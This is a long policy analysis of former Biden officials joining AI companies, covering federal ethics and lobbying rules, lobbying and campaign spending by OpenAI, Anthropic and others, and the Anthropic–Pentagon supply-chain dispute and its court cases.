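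A stricter bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have banned giant defense contractors from hiring senior officials, banned the hiring of contracting officials, and changed the section 1045 lobbying ban. It did not become law.

### Who has to register as a lobbyist

These rules apply whether or not the former official is a registered lobbyist. Registration is a separate disclosure requirement under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Under that act, an employee counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20% of their working time for the employer over a three-month period on lobbying, which includes preparing for contacts.

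That threshold works out to about one day a week. A policy director who meets legislators twice a month, and otherwise writes position papers and advises product teams, can easily stay below it. Someone who prepares other people's meetings full time but never contacts an official is not a lobbyist under the Act, no matter how useful the work is. Burke identified only two of the 14 people in his article on OpenAI as registered to lobby for the company, which is neither surprising under these rules nor a sign of wrongdoing. Lobbying registrations are therefore a poor guide to which former officials work on policy.

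### Biden's ethics pledge

On his first day in office, Biden issued Executive Order 13989, which required his political appointees to sign an ethics pledge with requirements beyond those in the statute. Presidents have imposed such pledges on and off since Bill Clinton did so in 1993. The Congressional Research Service's *Ethics Pledges and Other Executive Branch Appointee Restrictions Since 1993* (2021) covers this history.

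Biden's pledge extended the one-year cooling-off period to two years. Appointees also promised not to lobby senior executive branch officials for two years or until the end of the administration, whichever came later. For one year, former senior appointees could not help others prepare contacts that they were not allowed to make themselves. The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* (2025) calls this kind of help "shadow lobbying" and says it is common in Washington. The pledge closed much of the gap shown in the Q Company example for political appointees, but career officials did not have to sign it.

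Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order* reports that he did not replace it with his own pledge, although he had issued one in his first term. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revokes the order in one line of a list of 78 and has no clause about people who had already signed the pledge. But when Trump revoked his own first-term pledge in January 2021, he expressly released current and former employees from it.

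The promises Biden's appointees made have probably lapsed. A lawyer could argue from that difference that the appointees are still bound, since they made the promises in return for their jobs, but only the federal government could enforce the pledge, and only under the enforcement section of an order that no longer exists. For an appointee who left on 20 January 2025, the promises would have lasted a few hours. For those who left for OpenAI during 2024, any pledge they had signed would have applied until that day.

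### A worked example

An imaginary official leaves the CHIPS Program Office, the part of NIST that handled the chip subsidies, on 20 January 2025 and joins an AI developer. She is a political appointee who earns enough to count as senior but is not on the Executive Schedule, and she has worked nowhere else in government during the past year. She helped write the general rules for applicants and negotiated one chipmaker's award herself. Her staff handled a second award without her.

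The table applies section 207 to what she might do for her new employer, treating Biden's pledge as lapsed.

| Action | 2025 | 2026 | After 20 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask NIST for a change in general policy | No | Yes, once the year is up on 20 January | Yes |
| Lobby any agency about the award she negotiated | No | No | No, for as long as the award lasts |
| Lobby any agency about the award her staff handled | No | No | Yes |
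| Ask the export control bureau for a change in general policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lobby Congress | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advise colleagues on whom to call and what to say | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The longest restrictions in the table would hardly affect her new job, because they cover awards to two chipmakers, which an AI developer would seldom have reason to lobby about. The one-year ban on contacting NIST would affect her more, because NIST also houses the government's center for testing AI models. If the developer itself decided in 2026 to apply for a chip subsidy, she could sign the application, as long as the company had not been seeking one before she left. The regulations give a similar example, in which a National Science Foundation employee who designed a grant program may later represent an applicant.

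If the pledge had stayed in force, she would have had to avoid NIST until January 2027 and could not have helped her colleagues prepare to lobby it until January 2026. By August 2026, when the Revolving Door Project published its list, the one-year cooling-off period had ended for everyone who left with Biden.

### Rules for people who come back

A former official who returns to government from an AI company comes under another set of rules, about the official's own interests. One of them, section 208 of the criminal code, forbids officials to work on a particular matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* (2021) lists it among the conflict-of-interest statutes that all employees must take into account. An official who owns shares in an AI developer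 must generally sell them, get a waiver, or stay out of the matter (recusal). Section 208 covers more policy work than the permanent bar does, because it also applies to matters without named parties, such as a regulation aimed at AI developers as a group.

Section 208 also applies before an official leaves government. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, a chapter for law students, notes that officials must recuse themselves during job negotiations. The rule partly addresses the worry that officials go easy on a future employer, but it doesn't cover an official who merely hopes for an offer.

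Some restrictions remain after an official sells the shares. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, officials should normally stay out of specific-party matters involving anyone they worked for in the past year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. The agency can authorize them to take part anyway. An official who received an unusual payment of more than $10,000 from a former employer before entering government must normally stay out of that employer's matters for two years. The rule again does not cover general legislation. In one of its examples, a Labor Department employee may keep helping to draft a workplace safety bill even though it would raise costs for his wife's employer.

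Suppose someone leaves an AI company on 19 January 2029, sells all their shares, and joins a new administration the next day. Until January 2030, they should not evaluate bids for a contract the company is seeking, or help decide whether to investigate the company, unless the agency authorizes it. But from their first day they could draft the administration's bill on preemption or write purchasing standards for every AI vendor. If they had left the company in 2027 and worked at a university since then, this one-year restriction would not apply.

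Dardari is most concerned about former industry staff in AI policy and procurement jobs. The current rules offer some protection in procurement, when a former employer is bidding, but very little in AI policy once the official no longer holds shares in the company. A president taking office in 2029 could add to these rules by executive order. Biden's pledge, for instance, required new appointees to stay out of specific-party matters involving a former employer for two years.

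## What the companies ask of government: lobbying and campaign money

Dardari's third premise is that AI companies want light regulation, including preemption of state laws, and government contracts. Two kinds of public record help to test it. Companies that employ lobbyists must report every quarter how much they spent and which subjects they lobbied on, and super PACs must report their donors. (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.)

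### Lobbying totals for 2026

Dardari writes in the Revolving Door Project's newsletter that OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and paid $660,000 to outside firms. Anthropic spent $3.53 million and paid outside firms $1.54 million.

The larger figures are correct. Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter, and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by the political reform group Issue One, gives $1.97 million for the second. OpenAI spent $1.02 million and $1.2 million in the same quarters. *AI companies spend record sums on Washington lobbying* (Taffe, 2026) reports the same half-year totals. OpenAI's was nearly double what it had spent a year earlier, and Anthropic's was nearly triple.

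The smaller figures are already included in the larger ones, though Dardari's wording makes it easy to add them together. Under the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, a company with its own lobbyists must include payments to outside firms in its reported total. Anthropic therefore spent $3.53 million in all, not $5.07 million, and about 44% of it went to outside firms. OpenAI spent $2.22 million, about 30% of it on outside firms.

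Spending rose again over the summer. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July through September, 23% more than in the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own reports add up to $4.42 million. POGO may have added reports from outside lobbying firms to the companies' own, which would count some of the money twice. If so, the growth rate is more reliable than the total.

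Both labs spend far less than Meta. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) report that Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter and $5.99 million in the second. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that it spent another $5.9 million in the third, the most of any big technology company. The approximate totals for Google and Microsoft below come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Taffe's report.

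| Company | Lobbying, January–June 2026 | Former Biden officials on the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $13.1 million | 9 |
| Google | about $6.5 million | 9 at most |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | 9 at most |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | 14 |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | 22 |

Google's figure would be higher if it included all of its parent company, Alphabet, for which Issue One found $5.3 million in the second quarter alone.

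Among the three companies with exact counts, those with more former Biden officials spend less on lobbying. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, but the numbers suggest that most of OpenAI's 22 are not mainly lobbying the federal government. A company's reported lobbying spending must cover all staff time that goes into lobbying, including research and preparation by people who are not registered lobbyists. Excluding outside firms' fees, OpenAI reported about $1.56 million for six months. If its 22 former officials earned only $150,000 a year each, their pay for those months would be $1.65 million, and their real salaries are surely higher. Unless OpenAI underreported, they must have spent most of their time on work that the law doesn't count as federal lobbying. That work could be sales, data center planning or advice on state laws.

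### Who acted in the newsletter's cases

Dardari supports the claim about what the companies want with a series of cases in which a company, its executives or a trade group acted.

California's AB 1064 would have kept children from using AI chatbots unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of causing harm. Two trade groups, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, lobbied against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Dardari attributes the veto to the industry's opposition. In his veto message, Newsom said the restrictions were so broad that they might ban minors from using these products altogether. He could have taken that argument from lobbyists, but Dardari offers no evidence that lobbying was the deciding factor.

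OpenAI is a partner of both trade groups, according to Dardari, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) confirms this for Chamber of Progress. Being a partner is a weaker link than lobbying against the bill directly. Federal lobbying guidance distinguishes members who only pay dues from those who help plan a group's strategy, and Dardari doesn't say which kind OpenAI is.

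Dardari writes that OpenAI founded and funded a political committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, to gather support for a compromise initiative. Critics accused it of astroturfing, or passing off a company's campaign as a grassroots movement. If the account is right, OpenAI was willing to accept some rules on children's chatbots but wanted a large say in writing them.

Both companies pushed for faster federal permits for data centers. Anthropic's first-quarter filing lists permitting among its subjects, alongside supply chains and connections to the power grid. Faster permitting may be the closest thing the industry has to a common demand. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier. The demand also sets the companies against much of the public, since 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centers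 in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

On 6 May, Anthropic gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association. Dardari points out that state attorneys general of both parties had been acting against AI companies over harm to users, including children. Those companies have an obvious reason to want the attorneys general's goodwill, but Dardari doesn't name an investigation that any of them dropped or softened. Anthropic also pays Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with ties to Trump. Donations and lobbyists are ordinary ways of buying access to Republicans, and a company can use both without hiring a former Biden official.

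RAISE US, Gina Raimondo's retraining nonprofit, is the only case that features a prominent former Biden official. OpenAI and Anthropic are partners. Dardari says the nonprofit tells workers to accept that AI will displace them and to learn AI skills, and notes that it is working with Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, on an AI-run career site. Dardari doesn't report how much the companies contribute or what they get in return. The case fits the argument poorly because retraining is neither a looser rule nor a contract. A program that helps workers adjust could make it easier for politicians to avoid slowing AI down, but Dardari doesn't show that the companies joined for that reason.

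### State laws and preemption

Dardari writes that OpenAI has been "aggressively pushing" for preemption. In 2025, Trump's allies in Congress tried to use his main budget bill to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but they dropped the provision at the last minute after Senate Republicans objected. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws at odds with his "minimally burdensome" national policy. Bloomberg Government reports that "major AI industry players" favored a federal standard over separate state rules. Its publication *The AI Industry Boom* (2026) calls preemption a dominant subject of the year's AI lobbying.

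Anthropic broke with the rest of the industry on the ten-year ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in The New York Times in June 2025. That September the company endorsed SB 53, California's transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, before Newsom signed it.

OpenAI's approach also now involves more than asking Congress to override the states. Curi (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that Chris Lehane, who leads the company's lobbying, now talks of "reverse federalism", the idea that if a few large states pass similar laws, companies will in practice follow one national standard without any action by Congress. Curi also reports that OpenAI influenced the AI transparency laws of both California and New York.

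That is a better example of corporate influence over regulation than any in the newsletter, but it does not support the claim about Biden officials. Lehane worked for Clinton. The three people OpenAI hired for state policy in September 2026 were Chuck Schumer's daughter Jessica, who had served under Obama; Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who came from Meta; and Thomas MacLellan, a cybersecurity specialist.

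Staff with Democratic contacts would be more useful in Congress. A bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Republicans had only 53 seats in 2025 and 2026. So any company that wanted a lasting preemption law had to win over some Democrats, even with Trump's support. This gives AI companies a reason to employ former Biden officials now, whether or not a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028.

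### Money on opposite sides of elections

The split between the two labs is clearest in campaign spending. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favor lighter AI regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026. Dardari says OpenAI executives founded and funded it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, among the PAC's biggest funders, and reports that the couple also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. The donations came from the Brockmans rather than OpenAI, although a company's president has a large stake in how the government regulates it.

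Anthropic gave $20 million of company money to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favor AI safety rules (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). Amodei later gave $1 million of his own to a super PAC that wants safeguards on AI (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). The company also has a more conventional committee, AnthroPAC, which gives directly to candidates of both parties and relies on voluntary donations from employees of up to $5,000 a year each (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

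OpenAI's staff don't all share Brockman's politics. He opposed Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who defended the right of states to pass AI safety laws. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and to groups supporting him. At Anthropic, employees' political giving aligned with that of executives. A former official's job at OpenAI is therefore weak evidence of that person's views on AI regulation.

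In 2025 Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to its own super PACs, according to Issue One (2025). It also has its own disputes with government, mainly over children's safety on social media. Issue One accuses it of trying to add language to a Senate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, to give the industry complete legal immunity from claims about child safety and privacy.

The Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter campaign finance laws, takes a view closer to Dardari's. It counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors, and describes them as one industry's influence operation. The Center argues that a few very rich donors can drown out everyone else, and whether those donors agree with each other matters little to its argument. But the total is a misleading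 measure of how hard the industry is pushing for light regulation, because it combines money from donors who are trying to defeat each other's candidates.

Industry-wide lobbying figures have a similar problem, because they include lobbying against the AI companies. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reports a finding by the advocacy group Public Citizen that more than one in four federal lobbyists now work on AI. Some of them work for opponents of the AI companies, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI training and paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025.

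### Anthropic's bill

Anthropic supports more regulation than OpenAI's president does, but not everything safety advocates want. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a dangerous model, but only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators who test models would not need a license. The bill would also override some state laws.

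Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A court test that requires the government to prove a catastrophe is close before it can act could come too late. A developer might answer that without such a test, officials could hold up a product for years on a vague suspicion. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

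OpenAI took a milder approach in at least one case. According to the Revolving Door Project's profile of Sam Altman, the company worked with the White House on an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026. The order set up a voluntary arrangement for AI developers to give the government their models for up to 30 days of cybersecurity checks before release. Anthropic's draft would give the government legal power to stop a release.

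The draft, which became public after Dardari wrote, supports part of the newsletter's case. Anthropic opposed a blanket ban on state AI laws in 2025, but a year later it was circulating a bill that would override some of them. Dardari dismisses the company's reputation as the ethical alternative to its competitors ("It is anything but"), and a skeptic could see the bill as an attempt to get a mild law passed before Congress writes a strict one. But "lax regulations", the phrase at the top of the newsletter, poorly describes a bill that would let the government block Anthropic's own models. A more accurate version of the third premise is that each company wants rules that suit it, and these rules overlap on preemption and data centers but differ on how much power the government should have over new models.

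### Preparing for the 2028 election

Under Trump, the industry's most valuable access has come through its leaders. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen all sit on a White House advisory council on AI. Because that access depends on Trump, the companies have good reason to think about the next president.

*Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election* (Forlini, 2026) describes an Anthropic job advertisement for someone to build a program for the 2028 campaign. The hire will identify likely candidates in both parties, offer them and their advisers education on AI policy "on equal terms", and prepare Anthropic's executives to talk to them. The hire will also plan for the party platforms, the conventions and the transition. The new team will also run the company's political funding.

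Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which studies corporate political activity, told Forlini that companies normally deal with presidential campaigns through their government affairs staff and that he had not seen a program this formal. He thought it was meant to shape or stave off regulation. Katie Harbath, who runs a technology policy consultancy, called it the start of building relationships with "whomever will be in the White House in 2029". In the advertisement, Anthropic says it wants every serious candidate to understand the technology "and the case for governing it well".

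The advertisement is better evidence than the tracker that an AI company is preparing for the next administration, because Anthropic states its plans in it, and they cover both parties. The mention of the transition matters most for the Revolving Door Project's recommendation, because between the election and the inauguration a new president's team chooses many of the people who will run the agencies. A company that has spent two years teaching that team about AI will be well placed to suggest people for those jobs, including its own employees. But Anthropic does not mention placing staff in government in the advertisement, and a firm rule against appointing them would not stop the company from briefing the presidential candidates.

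### What lobbying reports leave out

The lobbying reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but not the positions it took. Nvidia and Anthropic both lobby on export controls, but their reports don't show that they disagree. Nvidia wants to sell its AI chips in China, while Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly argued for strict limits on such sales. Preemption does not appear by name in either of Anthropic's filings for the first half of 2026, though the entry for AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" could easily cover it.

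Anthropic's first-quarter filing lists seven lobbyists, at least two of whom held executive branch posts under Biden. Benjamin Merkel, listed as a new lobbyist, was Biden's liaison to the Senate for one year. Justin Maturo was a special assistant at the Defense Department from May 2024 to January 2025. Both had worked far longer in Congress. Merkel spent 12 years with Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat, before joining the White House, and any access he has to senators is at least as likely to come from that job as from his year with Biden.

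Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter adds the Commerce and Treasury departments to the offices its lobbyists contacted, along with both houses of Congress and the White House. But the form lists lobbyists and offices separately, so it doesn't show whether Merkel spoke to a senator, a White House aide or neither.

Lobbying reports leave out much of what former officials might do to help with sales. A call or meeting with the executive branch counts as a lobbying contact only if it is with certain officials, mainly White House staff, top political appointees, generals and admirals, and some political aides. Most career civil servants, even senior ones, aren't covered. If the cooling-off rules allowed it, a former defense official at an AI company could call the career manager of a Pentagon software program about a future purchase, and the company would not have to report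 the call as a lobbying contact. Advice from consultants can also go unreported. According to Bloomberg Government, the defense AI company TurbineOne pays a lobbying firm for help with its message on AI. The firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees stay private.

Even a complete list of contacts would not show which ones changed a decision. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and its models went offline while the company tried to negotiate. Anthropic's lobbyists contacted the department, among other offices, that quarter. By mid-July, the government had lifted the controls after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner. The safeguards alone may have been enough, or a well-connected employee may have helped settle which safeguards the department would accept. To find out, an investigator would need to know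 who attended the meetings and what the department was prepared to accept before they began. The law doesn't require a company to disclose either.

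## Contracts and conflicts: what the hires have and have not brought

OpenAI has hired more former Biden officials than any other company, and it hired its defense specialists early. If such hires bring in federal business, the effect should be visible in OpenAI's record. The table lists the company's main steps into defense and other federal work, and what is publicly known about any former official's role in each.

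| Date | Step | Known part of a former official |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on "military and warfare" uses | None; the hires came later |
| February–August 2024 | Hires Mulligan, Baker, Dwyer and Schwartz; General Nakasone joins the board | – |
| December 2024 | Partnership with Anduril on defense against drones | Not documented |
| June 2025 | Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million | Not documented, though such agreements were part of Mulligan's job |
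| August 2025 | Offers ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each | Not documented |
| February 2026 | Agreement to take over Anthropic's role at the Pentagon | Joseph Larson directed the deal, according to Burke |

The hires came before the contracts, which fits Dardari's argument. But OpenAI had already decided to seek military work when it made the hires, and that decision could have led to both.

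The June 2025 agreement was with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, for prototypes of AI tools for combat and office work. The $200 million was a ceiling, and the Defense Department committed only about $2 million at the start. Mulligan very likely worked on the agreement. A month later, though, the same office gave Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreements with the same ceiling. The tracker lists far fewer former Biden officials at Google and xAI than at OpenAI, but all four companies had an advanced model.

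The agreement also came five months into Trump's second term, so any help Mulligan or Baker gave probably depended little on friends in senior government positions.

The $1 offer brought in almost no revenue. OpenAI may hope to charge more once agencies depend on the product, but the deal is not yet one of the "lucrative contracts" that the Revolving Door Project says the industry wants.

Larson's part in the 2026 agreement is the only documented link. He had been a deputy head of the same Pentagon AI office, which opened in 2022, so he almost certainly served there under Biden. The newsletter lacks an example like this, of a former official leading a company's negotiations with his old department.

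Even so, Larson didn't create the opportunity. According to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026), Sam Altman announced the agreement on the evening of 27 February, hours after Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that until then Anthropic had been the only large commercial AI developer with models approved for use there, through a partnership with Palantir. Larson may be the reason OpenAI was ready to step in so quickly. The Brockmans' gift to a pro-Trump super PAC may also have helped, and no public evidence separates their effects.

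### Anthropic's rise at the Pentagon

Anthropic got into defense work before it hired any of the Biden officials whose starting dates are known. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the first of those Biden officials to join, started in March 2025, the same month the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work.

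The Pentagon's security agency then gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, Claude received the highest federal cloud security authorization for unclassified work. The two-year agreement worth up to $200 million came in July. In August, Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government.

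Former officials could well have helped with the later steps. Clearances and authorizations are slow, and someone who has worked on them in government would know what reviewers look for. Lin describes the approvals without mentioning anyone's help.

The Biden hires reportedly annoyed Trump's officials, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI and crypto czar, attacked them in public. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* dates his open quarrel with Anthropic's leaders to October 2025. Sacks accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture by stoking fear of AI, and objected to rules he thought would hurt startups. The Revolving Door Project also worries about capture, but Dardari expects the companies to get rules that are too weak.

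### The break with the Pentagon

In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on its own AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove all restrictions on use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Both were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see what the department did with the model.

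Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which left little room for compromise.

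Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors, none of which would ever have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

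Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation is dated 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here".

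### Were the Biden hires a cause?

Given the timing, the hires are unlikely to be the main reason Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon. Several former Biden officials already worked at the company when the Trump administration signed the agreements of July and August 2025. The Pentagon began demanding unrestricted use of Anthropic's models only that fall. OpenAI, which had hired even more Biden officials, replaced Anthropic within hours.

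The government's stated reasons don't include the hires either. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal", but neither mentioned Biden or his former staff. Michael's memo complained about four things:

- Anthropic's contract terms were stricter than the law.
- The company had allegedly asked for a role in approving operations.
- It had become hostile in the press during the negotiations.
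- Its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during a military operation.

In a message to employees that leaked to the press, Amodei explained why he thought Anthropic was out of favor. According to Lin's summary, he said the company hadn't supported Trump, had supported AI regulation, and had held to its limits on military use. He didn't mention the hires, though he had every reason to list political grievances.

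The contract dispute may not be the whole explanation, however. Fortune reported that the limits Altman said the Pentagon would respect were essentially the ones Anthropic had asked for. If so, the department punished one company over terms it was willing to give another. The two arrangements may have differed in important ways, since Amodei dismissed OpenAI's as "safety theater". But Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing the government in public. Officials who already saw Anthropic as a company that took in Biden's people would have been quicker to take offense. The hires could plausibly have made the quarrel worse in this way, though no document in Lin's account of the dispute shows that they did.

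The former officials didn't prevent the break, either. Amodei himself negotiated with Michael by email, and he took the company's head of policy, Sarah Heck, to the meeting with Hegseth. After Trump's order, the leaders of Homeland Security, Joel Meyer's old department, told staff to block Claude, as other agencies did. This is a weak test of Meyer's value, because agencies have little choice about following a direct order from the president.

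### Where the court cases stand

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Lin ruled for the company in San Francisco, provisionally on 26 March and in full on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process, and exceeded its authority under the supply-chain risk law, which Congress wrote to guard against sabotage by adversaries. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another vendor but could not impose penalties this broad. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

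The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon on the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and said the refusal of terms had prompted Hegseth's decision, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in continued use of Claude, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges delayed the effect of their decision.

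On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Washington case matters more to Anthropic's Pentagon business than the victory in San Francisco, since one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of the department's systems.

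Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed a brief on the government's side and makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he argues that the military faces real uncertainty if a vendor it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Anthropic responds that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand, as Law360 reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

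A company can get help from former officials without employing them, as the briefs supporting Anthropic show. Leon Panetta, Obama's defense secretary, filed one, as did groups of former service secretaries and former senior national security officials. Employees of OpenAI and Google backed their competitor in a personal capacity, and Chamber of Progress and TechNet, the trade groups that Dardari links to OpenAI, also supported it. The briefs did not persuade two of the three judges.

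### Mythos and the export controls

The administration began talking to Anthropic again within weeks of blacklisting it. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, Amodei discussed possible cooperation with senior White House officials. According to news reports around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model.

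Anthropic's Mythos model explains the thaw better than the hiring of Harrison Fields, a former Trump aide, which The Daily Beast suggested might have had something to do with it. Officials who wanted Mythos had to deal with Anthropic regardless of who worked there. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) described the administration defending the designation in court while it tried to work out how to use Mythos against cyber threats.

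Relations soured again when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the June export controls, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). *OpenAI Snags Gemini Co-Lead And Trump’s AI Aide Pre-IPO* reports that officials cited national security after learning of a way around the safeguards on the public model, Fable. That reason is consistent with the episode ending in new safeguards, although an administration on better terms with the company might have settled the matter informally.

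Anthropic also had Republican connections by then. In February 2026, shortly before Trump's ban, it appointed Chris Liddell, a White House deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board. If the appointment was meant to protect the company from the administration, it didn't work in time to prevent the ban. Things might have gone worse without him, but no one can check that.

### Hiring from the Trump side

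Anthropic said it appointed Liddell because its board needed his "judgement and experience" as AI's effect on society grows. The Washington Examiner noted that the company employs lobbying firms tied to both parties.

OpenAI's recruits from the Trump administration include Dean Ball, the main author of its AI Action Plan. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reports that OpenAI hired him in June 2026 to lead a new policy team before its planned public share sale. *OpenAI Snags Gemini Co-Lead* describes him as a direct line into federal policymaking. But Ball had joined briefs supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon in March and April, so a company that only wanted to please the administration could have found a safer choice. AI companies have also recruited Sihao Huang and Thomas Lind from the Trump side, as well as people from the intelligence services.

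Dan Driscoll, Trump's former Army Secretary, is the most senior of these hires. OpenAI announced on 2 November 2026, two months after he left the Pentagon, that he would be its senior counselor for national security modernization. OpenAI says he will advise its public and private partners on using AI to improve security in the United States and allied countries, according to *OpenAI's hire of former Pentagon official Dan Driscoll is part of 'trend'* (Rogelberg, 2026). Altman spoke of spreading "democratic AI" abroad. Driscoll said he wanted to help the United States and its allies use the technology responsibly.

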